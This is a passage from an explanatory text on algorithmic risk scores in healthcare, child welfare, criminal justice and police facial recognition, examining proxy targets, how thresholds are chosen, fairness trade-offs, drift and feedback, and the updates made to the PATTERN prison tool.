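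Black patients were sicker at the same predicted cost because the health system spent less on them when they were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, it spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients. The researchers suggest possible reasons including difficulty with transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reason, predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the gap in health.

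To see how much the proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target variable. They then looked at the patients in the top 3 per cent of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
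| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group then accounted for less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to treat illness would accept that. Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money would do better to target avoidable costs than total costs, because these programmes save money chiefly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care.

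The study's most prominent figure is a larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a hospital cannot know in advance, so the rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new target variable could achieve.

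Doctors corrected very little of the problem. They could enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile after looking at their records, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each score band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

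The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study was published, the researchers and the manufacturer were working to include such improvements in a later version.

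In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called on manufacturers to audit their predictions for parity before a product reaches patients. Such an audit would have missed the bias here if it had compared predictions only with costs, so an auditor also needs a measure of health that the developers did not use as the target.

### Arrests as a record of crime

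COMPAS, a learned model that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". As Jacobs and Wallach note, this includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Where police watch some groups more closely, they learn about more of those groups' crimes, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of rearrest, just as casual workers were more likely to have an overpayment on record. Comparing COMPAS with a rival product may not expose the fault, because if both developers used arrests, the scores will tend to agree even where both are wrong.

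### Removal from home as a sign of harm

The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a learned model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, that predicts what the child welfare system itself will do. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For all other calls, screeners have seen the model's score since August 2016. These calls concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, and they made up 79 per cent of the total in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). The model draws on county records about the people involved, including jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental health treatment.

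The proxy has changed. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the score predicted either another referral to the agency or the child's removal from home. The later target is removal within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes this as predicting safety problems so serious that a judge orders the removal.

There is a reasonable case for this proxy. Judges order a removal when they see an imminent and unresolved danger, and the county records each removal. A removal is also better evidence of harm than another phone call, which may come from a hostile neighbour.

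But removal also reflects what the agency does. A court is unlikely to remove a child unless somebody has investigated the family, and caseworkers and judges differ in how readily they act. The target variable therefore counts children as safe if nobody notices their injuries and as harmed if a court removes them needlessly. Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) add in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* that most investigations begin with an allegation of "neglect", a category broad enough to include families whose main problem is poverty. The score also helps determine which families the agency investigates, so it influences the removals that developers later use to check its accuracy.

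Parents who read the county's current description of the score would not learn that someone chose removal from the home as a proxy for harm. An earlier version of Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* explained that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement". The current version, which presents the tool as still in use, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Researchers who studied the tool in 2026, two of whom had helped to build it, still describe it as predicting removal.

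Residents probably had little say in that choice. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's documents, which list community engagement as a priority and mention six meetings about the project. At the meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it would use only data the county already had. A resident could accept this and still reject removal as a measure of harm. The outsiders named in the official evaluation of the process were mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge.

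### From a probability to a mandatory investigation

The most detailed audit is *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU is a campaigning organisation and critical of the tool, but the county gave the researchers its data and the model's weights, so they could test their criticisms.

The developers turned each child's probability of removal into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5 per cent of the children in their test data. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted probability ranks in the top 5 per cent, not that removal is likely. Courts later removed fewer than half of the children with that score.

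The county's rules then combine the scores of everyone in the household:

- If anyone scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the agency must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule.
- If everyone scores 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the tool recommends no investigation.
- In all other cases, the screener decides.

Suppose somebody calls about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The eldest child's score makes an investigation mandatory, although the call was not about that child. The county already had a policy of assessing every child in a household before it adopted the tool, but it could have shown screeners all three scores instead of only the highest. Using the highest score widened the racial gap. Black and other children were about equally likely to receive most individual scores, but using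 the highest score in each household put 33 per cent of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20 per cent of others. Household size did not explain the difference.

The auditors also retrained the model without some of its inputs. Like the developers, they measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.739 with all its inputs and 0.737 without juvenile probation records. These records affected 27 per cent of Black households and 9 per cent of others, so the developers were accepting a large racial difference for almost no extra accuracy. In a footnote, the developers had called one of their cut-offs for choosing inputs "rather arbitrary".

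Leaving out every input that recorded whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits also gave 0.737. A parent cannot change such facts. But dropping them would have narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points among referrals involving five or more people.

A record of mental health or addiction treatment could raise a person's score by up to three points over that of someone otherwise identical in the data, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. According to HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that worked with the ACLU on the investigation, the US Department of Justice was also concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities.

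The audit covered a 2021 version of the model, and the county was already using a newer one when the results appeared. The researchers twice asked the county for comment but had received none by publication. The county has answered other critics, including the Associated Press, whose 2022 article on racial disparities it called inaccurate on several points. It made its main defence in *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County DHS, 2017), where it agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, and that not using it would therefore be ethically troubling.

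### Whether people do worse without the score

The county has a serious defence, which is that every proxy is imperfect and a screener without a score still has to judge from signs such as the caller's tone or a parent's old arrest. According to the county's earlier web page, screeners used to dismiss 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and send 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones for investigation. But "risk" there probably means the model's own estimate, in which case these figures count every disagreement with the model as a human mistake.

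*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) offers better evidence by comparing the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. Beforehand, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation if it involved a Black child rather than a White one. The gap was still 6 points among referrals that the model would have scored the same. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or almost half. The effect on removals was similar when the comparison group was cases that the law always required the county to investigate.

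These results are compatible with the ACLU's. The ACLU examined what the tool would recommend, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examined what staff decided with and without it. A tool can treat racial groups unequally and still leave a smaller gap than unaided staff did. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, which is a reason to replicate the study. A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether removal is a good stand-in for harm. It found fewer false positives and false negatives, but defined both by later removals. The county's 2019 impact evaluation was less favourable, finding that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure.

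How far staff follow the scores also matters. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied screeners in Allegheny after a technical fault showed them some incorrect scores, and found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff evidently had useful information of their own, so a fair test should compare staff using the tool with staff working without it.

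That test also needs an outcome that the agency does not produce itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills that gave workers in a different child protection system access to a risk score for some cases. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This is stronger evidence than any count of removals, because an injury is a harm whatever the agency does about it. But only 4 per cent of the children in that system were Black, and, unlike in Allegheny, the score did not trigger mandatory investigations. Counting injuries also misses most neglect and the distress that needless investigations cause.

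Other programmes would need different evidence. The benefits office could open a random sample of files each year and check how many overpayments the model and the investigators would each have found. A hospital could offer places at random to patients with a range of illnesses, which would test the assumption that the sickest benefit most. Employers that screen job applicants with software could check whether high scorers do the job better. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) knows of no vendor of such software that has allowed an independent audit of validity, although bias audits are common. In one test by journalists, a video-interview tool scored the same candidate much higher when a bookshelf was added to the background. Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer may lose little by using the software.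 Showing that a tool does no worse than the people it replaces is therefore a poor argument for using it.

Such evidence can show that a proxy misses something, or that staff do better with a score than without one, but it cannot always show which of two proxies is better. If a model trained on injuries and a model trained on chronic neglect each predict their targets well but flag different families, the county still has to decide which children its caseworkers should visit first.

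## Setting the threshold at which a score triggers action

Even a model with a well-chosen target variable produces only scores, so somebody still has to set the threshold. The two engineers at the invented benefits office disagreed about it because they weighed needless investigations and missed overpayments differently. A short formula converts such weights into a threshold, and an outsider can use it in reverse to estimate the weights from a threshold already in use.

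### From error costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a file contains an overpayment. If investigators open the file, there is a chance of 1 − p that they trouble somebody whom the office has paid correctly. Call the cost of that false positive c_FP. If they leave the file closed, there is a chance of p that they miss an overpayment, at a cost of c_FN. Opening the file is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

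(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Rearranging gives the rule:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to express them in euros. If one missed overpayment is as bad as four needless investigations, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

The rule works only with a calibrated score. Suppose only one in ten of the files scored 20 per cent contains an overpayment. An office with a threshold of 0.2 would then be acting at a true probability of 0.1, as if a missed case weighed nine times as much as a needless investigation. Some scores are not probabilities (Allegheny County's scores from 1 to 20 are ranks), and they cannot go into the formula until somebody has checked what probability each one corresponds to in practice.

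The rule also leaves out the cost of a correct investigation. If every investigation costs k, whatever it finds, the threshold becomes (c_FP + k) / (c_FP + c_FN). With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and k = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

### Reading the costs back from a threshold

Agencies rarely publish the weights they give to errors, and many have probably never chosen any. But anyone who knows the results at two thresholds can work out what an agency's choice between them implies about how it weights errors.

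Suppose a second benefits office could use a strict threshold that flags 300 files, 150 of them correctly, or a loose one that flags 1,000, 300 of them correctly. The loose threshold adds 150 correct flags and 550 wrong ones. An office that picks it is treating each extra correct case as worth at least 550 / 150, or about 3.7, wrongful investigations. The overall ratio at the loose threshold, 700 wrong flags to 300 correct ones, is only about 2.3, which understates how many wrongful investigations the office accepts for each extra correct case.

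If the office also rejected an even looser threshold, that sets an upper limit on the weight it gives to finding a case. Suppose the rejected option would have flagged 2,000 files, 350 of them correctly. The extra 1,000 flags would have included 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones, or 19 wrong flags for each correct one. The office's choice then makes sense only if it considers finding one case as important as avoiding between 3.7 and 19 wrongful investigations.

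This describes what the policy amounts to, but it doesn't show what anyone at the office believes, because a manager may have kept the vendor's default without looking at the alternatives. A legislator could still ask the manager to defend what the policy amounts to. The same question arises whenever an agency moves a threshold without changing the model, as the US Justice Department did with the cut points of its prison risk tool.

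### Capacity and performance targets

Many offices set the threshold according to how many staff they have, or to meet a target for results. The three methods give very different thresholds for the first office's 10,000 files, which score 60, 20 or 2 per cent.

| How the office sets the threshold | Files opened | Overpaid claimants found | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs: a missed case weighs as much as four needless investigations | 1,000 | 320 | 680 |
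| Capacity: staff can open 300 files | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Target: find 70 per cent of the 500 overpaid claimants | 2,500 | 350 | 2,150 |

The target in the last row requires investigators to find 350 overpaid claimants, but the files scored 20 per cent or more contain only 320. To find the other 30, investigators would have to open about 1,500 files from the group scored 2 per cent, with 49 needless investigations for each overpayment. Whoever wrote the target might well have refused to accept so many needless investigations if anyone had shown them these figures.

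A good reason to set the threshold by capacity is that flagging files nobody has time to open helps no one. But the threshold then moves with the budget. If the office hired more investigators, it would start opening files scored 2 per cent, although an investigation would be just as frightening for the claimant. An office could use both methods. It would set the lowest score that justifies an investigation by weighing the consequences of each kind of error, and if staff could not open every file above that score, they would start with the highest scores.

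A threshold is harder to match to capacity when an alert only encourages people to come forward. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, give the example of 100 people who each have a 10 per cent chance of requesting a service, such as a medical screening. An alert raises that chance to 60 per cent. If a clinic with 40 places alerts the 40 people with the highest scores, it can expect 30 requests, 24 from the people alerted and 6 from the rest, which leaves ten places empty. To fill all 40, it should alert 60 people.

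If the clinic has only ten places and gives them out at random among those who ask, low-risk people take places from high-risk ones, and the clinic does best by alerting 30 people. If it alerted only enough people to fill its places, it would alert nobody, because ten people would ask anyway. On the example's assumptions, it would then serve about five people who need the service, compared with about seven if it alerted 30.

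In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 per cent of the benefit that the best one achieved. But Chan and colleagues measure benefit as the number of people in need who receive the service, so flagging someone wrongly matters only because it uses up a place. That is reasonable for a screening appointment but much less so for a fraud investigation.

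### One threshold and two groups

A threshold can also burden some groups more than others, even if the score is calibrated for each group and the office treats everyone with the same score alike. Suppose there are two groups of 100 claimants each. Everyone scores either 60 or 20 per cent, and the office investigates anyone who scores 50 per cent or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants scored 60 per cent | 50 | 20 |
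| Claimants scored 20 per cent | 50 | 80 |
| Overpaid claimants | 40 | 28 |
| Correctly paid claimants | 60 | 72 |
| Correctly paid claimants investigated | 20 | 8 |
| **False-positive rate** | **33%** | **11%** |
| Overpaid claimants missed | 10 | 16 |
| **False-negative rate** | **25%** | **57%** |

A correctly paid member of Group A is three times as likely to face an investigation as a correctly paid member of Group B. More of Group A's members have high scores, and 40 per cent of the people with high scores are innocent.

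A dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, made this problem famous. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of White defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that, in the same results, a high rating was about equally likely to be right for either group.

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows why the two findings go together. Let b be the share of a group that is truly positive, v the share of flagged people who are truly positive, and m the share of positive people whom the system misses. It follows from the definitions that:

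false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Group A's false-positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33 per cent. If two groups have the same precision (v) and miss rate (m) but different base rates (b), their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome being predicted get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. All three can hold only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the model predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those two situations is approximately true.

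Neither proof shows which condition an agency should give up. The office could equalise the false-positive rates by also investigating 20 of the Group B claimants who scored 20 per cent, but it would still investigate no one in Group A with the same score. Nor do the proofs show that any particular system has the smallest gap possible, since a more accurate model could reduce errors in both groups. Because b is a recorded share, some or all of the difference between the groups may also come from the proxy, as it did with the casual workers.

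### A setting on the Police National Database

British police changed a facial recognition threshold in 2024 to reduce a difference between groups, then changed it back. Detectives use a learned model from the company Cognitec to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Like other facial recognition systems, the model turns each face into a numerical template and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. It drops pairs scoring below the threshold and lists the rest as possible matches.

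A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person, so police must test the software to find out how often a given score is right. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it in the winter of 2023. According to the policing minister's parliamentary answer in *Police* (Jones, 2026), draft results showing a possible bias reached the department in March 2024, ministers learned of it that October, the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the public heard in December 2025.

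Most of what is known about the threshold comes from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

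Police in England and Wales made 252,798 searches of this kind in 2024, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. At that rate, the higher threshold would have reduced the number of searches with a possible match from about 11,800 a month to 2,900. Whether that reduction was worthwhile depends on how many of the 8,900 lost results included the right person. If 1,000 did, choosing the lower threshold implies that a correct identification is worth at least 7.9 searches that return only wrong faces. If only 100 did, the figure rises to 88, and the police chiefs' percentages are compatible with either number of correct results.

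The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person was in the database. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups. That wording is rather mild, given that Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings Black women received false positives almost 100 times as often as White women. POST gives a false-positive rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the highest of any group.

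The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces now use. They had not told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with both, and called this "disappointing". Police chiefs had therefore raised and lowered the threshold more than a year before the regulator knew about the bias.

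Keeping a facial recognition threshold secret seems to protect little, because a burglar caught on camera cannot do much with the knowledge that it is 0.8. Secrecy has a clearer purpose in tax audits, where a dishonest taxpayer could rewrite a return to avoid a trigger. Government already publishes the equivalent threshold for some live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The official table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead.

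Police forces choose their own thresholds for live facial recognition. PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* found that most used 0.64, while Suffolk and Essex used 0.55 with a different company's software. No law required either figure, and the Home Office kept no record of the thresholds because forces publish their own.

The public can learn little from a published threshold without the error rates that go with it. Each company's software has its own scale, so 0.55 on one system may be stricter than 0.64 on another. An error rate also depends on what it is a share of. The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong. POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003 per cent, which must be a share of all the faces scanned. As a share of alerts, it is about 0.5 per cent. The smaller figure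 is relevant to anyone who walks past a camera, but a person stopped by an officer would care about the larger one.

### The police case for a lower threshold

The police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement quoted by DESIblitz, saying the decision "was not taken lightly" and aimed to protect the public from people who could cause harm. In terms of the cost formula, this amounts to claiming that false negatives do a lot of harm and false positives little. A missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. A wrong face on a list takes up about a minute of a trained operator's time, provided the operator rejects it. An investigating officer checks any match the operator accepts, and police must find other evidence before they act.

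This argument has some merit. The Home Office's consultation paper *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025) credits searches of this kind with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. If the checks work, a threshold that removes three-quarters of the searches with possible matches could leave serious crimes unsolved for little benefit.

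Human review of face recognition matches would reduce errors, but if it worked equally well for everyone, it would not remove the difference between groups. Suppose the software returns a wrong face in 10 per cent of searches for one group and 0.1 per cent for another, and reviewers wrongly accept one in a hundred of those faces. In 100,000 searches for each group, police would follow 100 wrong leads in the first group and one in the second, the same hundredfold ratio as before review.

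Recent evidence suggests that the checks do not always work. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings published that November. Some officers had relied on possible matches without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

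Poor records also weaken the claim that nobody came to harm, because police forces can report only the mistakes they notice. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, had already said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", as DIGIT reported. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

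CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's count of searches, 291,341 in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, compared with 56 per cent before the 2024 change. The two figures may not cover the same searches, and better pictures could explain part of the rise. So could an even lower threshold, which outsiders cannot rule out while the setting is secret.

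Police could have used different thresholds for different searches. The more serious the crime, the more harm a missed match does, and the lower the threshold the formula gives. Suffolk Police already has a similar rule for its live cameras. The force normally keeps the threshold at or above 0.55, but a senior officer can set it lower in an emergency, such as the hours after a terrorist attack. Somebody would have to decide which crimes justify a lower threshold. Parliament made a similar decision when it listed the offences that determine how long police may keep a person's DNA and fingerprints.

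### Who would set the threshold under the planned law

No statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for bias by race or sex. That ruling gives police a reason to test their systems, but the equality duty behind it requires them only to give "due regard" to the results and doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

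Regulators have had some influence within this framework. The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had stopped using its live cameras before its audit because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). PoliticsHome had earlier reported only one false match in Essex, so a low count of known errors evidently did not reassure the force.

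The government consulted the public on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026. In its consultation paper, it said that Parliament, ministers, independent overseers and the police should share the burden of "threshold setting". The phrase there means deciding how serious a purpose must be to justify intruding on people's privacy, not setting a match score. The government also suggested that a new oversight body could set standards to help ensure that the technology is scientifically valid, and these might cover match-score thresholds.

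In November 2026 the government announced its plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new independent watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, be able to seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. A statute will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence. The government will write a binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog, and forces will be allowed to use only technology that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

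The announcement does not say who will set match thresholds. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but listed several gaps in them. He asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge, and which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code. The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament.

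The Home Office has been more specific about Idemia's algorithm, which will replace Cognitec's. Its recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's tests. After that, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests, police can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Unless the new law or code prevents this, police chiefs could therefore move the threshold again, much as they did in 2024.

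Choosing a threshold may become easier. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the Idemia software, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, found the right person in every test search and produced no false positives for any group. The impossibility results do not apply to a system that predicts perfectly, as this one did in the test, and such a system would leave police with almost nothing to trade off. Real searches will probably be less accurate, because pictures from street cameras are often blurred or partly blocked.

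The result also holds only within that range. A law that requires a bias test but doesn't restrict the threshold would allow a force to run the software at one where nobody has shown it to be fair. The old software is also still in use. Officials had expected its replacement to be in use during 2026, but forces can now adopt it only from 2027.

### Asking people what an error costs

In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 64 per cent supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. The survey measured support for the technology in general, so a police chief cannot use it to work out how many wrong matches people would accept for each correct one, which is the figure the formula requires.

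Courts in the United States may jail people awaiting trial if they seem dangerous, and many use risk scores to help decide. To compare the harm of detention with the harm of crime, the law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between spending a given time in jail and being the victim of a given crime (*Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, 2022). By varying the time and the crime, they could estimate how long a stay in jail people considered as bad as, say, a robbery. Respondents had to imagine themselves as both the person jailed and the victim, so they could not treat jail as something that happens only to other people.

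Everyone whom a court detains before trial is legally innocent, including those who would have gone on to commit a crime. Stevenson and Mayson therefore count the harm of jail in full for every detainee. It works like the fixed cost k in the earlier formula, and detention is justified only when:

probability of the crime > harm of the detention / harm of the crime

If people thought a month in jail was half as bad as an assault, a court could detain somebody for a month only if the chance of preventing an assault was above 50 per cent. If they thought the two were equally bad, the court could not detain somebody even when doing so was certain to prevent an assault.

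Respondents regarded even short stays in jail as very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention is justified only for defendants who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify such people. On this view, courts' thresholds are far too low, and better calibration would not help.

The survey is a reasonable way to begin a public argument about how bad each kind of error is, but an agency could not simply adopt its answers as a threshold. Most respondents have presumably never been in jail, and may think it better or worse than it is. A typical answer also doesn't show how much the harm varies between people, since one person can lose a job over a week in jail while another's life stays much the same. The comparison also leaves out the harm to the detainee's children and to neighbours frightened by a crime. A similar survey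 for facial recognition could ask whether people would rather have police wrongly question them as a suspect or fail to identify the person who burgled their home, but people's answers would probably depend on how often police had stopped them before.

Some people also object that the state should never jail anyone for a crime they have not yet committed. No survey can resolve this objection, because these people would reject every threshold, whatever ratio the majority preferred.

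## Changing the system after it is in use

Any choice the benefits office has made, from the objective to the threshold, can change the week after launch. Whether anyone outside the office notices depends mostly on the kind of change.

| Update | Example at the benefits office | Who outside the team would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The data scientist refits the model to last year's findings | Probably nobody, although some claimants' scores change |
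| Moving the threshold | The office acts at 60 per cent instead of 20 | Anyone who sees that investigations have dropped from 1,000 to 300 |
| Changing the proxy | The model predicts overpayments above 500 euros instead of all overpayments | Probably nobody, until different sorts of people start to face investigation |
| Replacing a vendor's model | A supplier installs a new language model to sort claimants' letters | Possibly nobody, even among the managers |
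| Changing the rules of use | Investigators must now give a reason for closing a flagged file | The investigators, but not claimants |

Even a change to the threshold can go unnoticed if the agency publishes no figures. British police chiefs changed theirs twice in 2024 without the regulator knowing. Publishing the threshold does not reveal the other four changes. Retraining, for example, can move hundreds of people above a 20 per cent threshold without any change to the threshold.

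A new model from the supplier is probably the hardest change to spot. Suppose a committee has approved the written instructions for sorting letters, and the supplier then replaces the model. The instructions stay the same word for word, but the new model may mark fewer letters as urgent. The office could detect this by regularly running the software on a set of old letters with agreed answers. It could also require the supplier, by contract, to announce every change.

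### Drift and feedback

A system can start treating people differently even if nobody updates it. Drift means that the world changes while the model stays the same.

At launch, the office's threshold of 20 per cent selected 1,000 of its 10,000 files. Suppose that over the next three years 600 claimants with scores of 2 per cent take up delivery work. The model gives higher scores to people with irregular earnings, so these claimants' scores rise to 20 per cent, although they are no more likely than before to be overpaid. The same threshold now selects 1,600 files, or 16 per cent of claimants instead of 10 per cent.

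Only 12 of the 600 delivery workers are overpaid, so the true rate of overpayment among files scored 20 per cent falls to 152 in 1,300, or about 12 per cent. Opening those files makes sense only if a missed overpayment is at least 7.6 times as bad as a needless investigation, but the managers had settled on a ratio of four. The office's policy has become much harsher without any update to the system, so a log of updates would not show the change.

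Feedback occurs when a system's actions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. For example, extra investigations of casual workers made them look like a higher risk. Santoro imagines the same effect in a city platform that sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded incidents.

Retraining is the usual fix for drift, but it can make feedback worse. Retraining the office's model on new findings would correct its overestimate of the risk from delivery workers. But if those findings come only from files the model selected, they will also reinforce its focus on casual workers. A yearly random sample of files would help with both drift and feedback.

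### A prison score with a public record

The United States has an unusually full public record of updates to PATTERN, which the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Its developers fitted a model to data on past releases, then turned the results into a points sheet that scores facts such as age, criminal record and courses completed. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The proxy for general reoffending is a rearrest or a return to federal prison within three years of release.

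Cut points divide the totals into minimum, low, medium and high risk. The line between low and medium matters most. Eligible prisoners below it can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, instead of 10. They can also generally use their credits to move early to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release, while prisoners above it have to petition the warden to do so.

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review, validate and publish the risk assessment system every year. Each review must cover any changes, test the system statistically and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The institute, which is the Justice Department's research arm, hired outside academics to do the review.

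The department also published a first version in July 2019 and invited outside comments. It then dropped two items that people believed made racial disparities worse: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The bureau didn't begin scoring people until January 2020, after these changes.

A year later the first review reported several errors. The official scoring sheets gave the wrong points for three items, and one of the men's cut points was wrong. The developers had also made mistakes in the data they used to calculate the points, for example by counting each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. When the reviewers applied a corrected model to everyone in custody on 28 November 2020, 5,130 men, or 4.2 per cent, moved between low and medium risk. The old version had rated 2,337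 of them too low and 2,793 too high.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported that staff often made mistakes when they filled in the scoring sheets by hand. For more than 20 per cent of prisoners, the risk level on record differed from the one calculated by the Federal Bureau of Prisons' software. The bureau automated the scoring in 2021.

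### Moving the prison cut points

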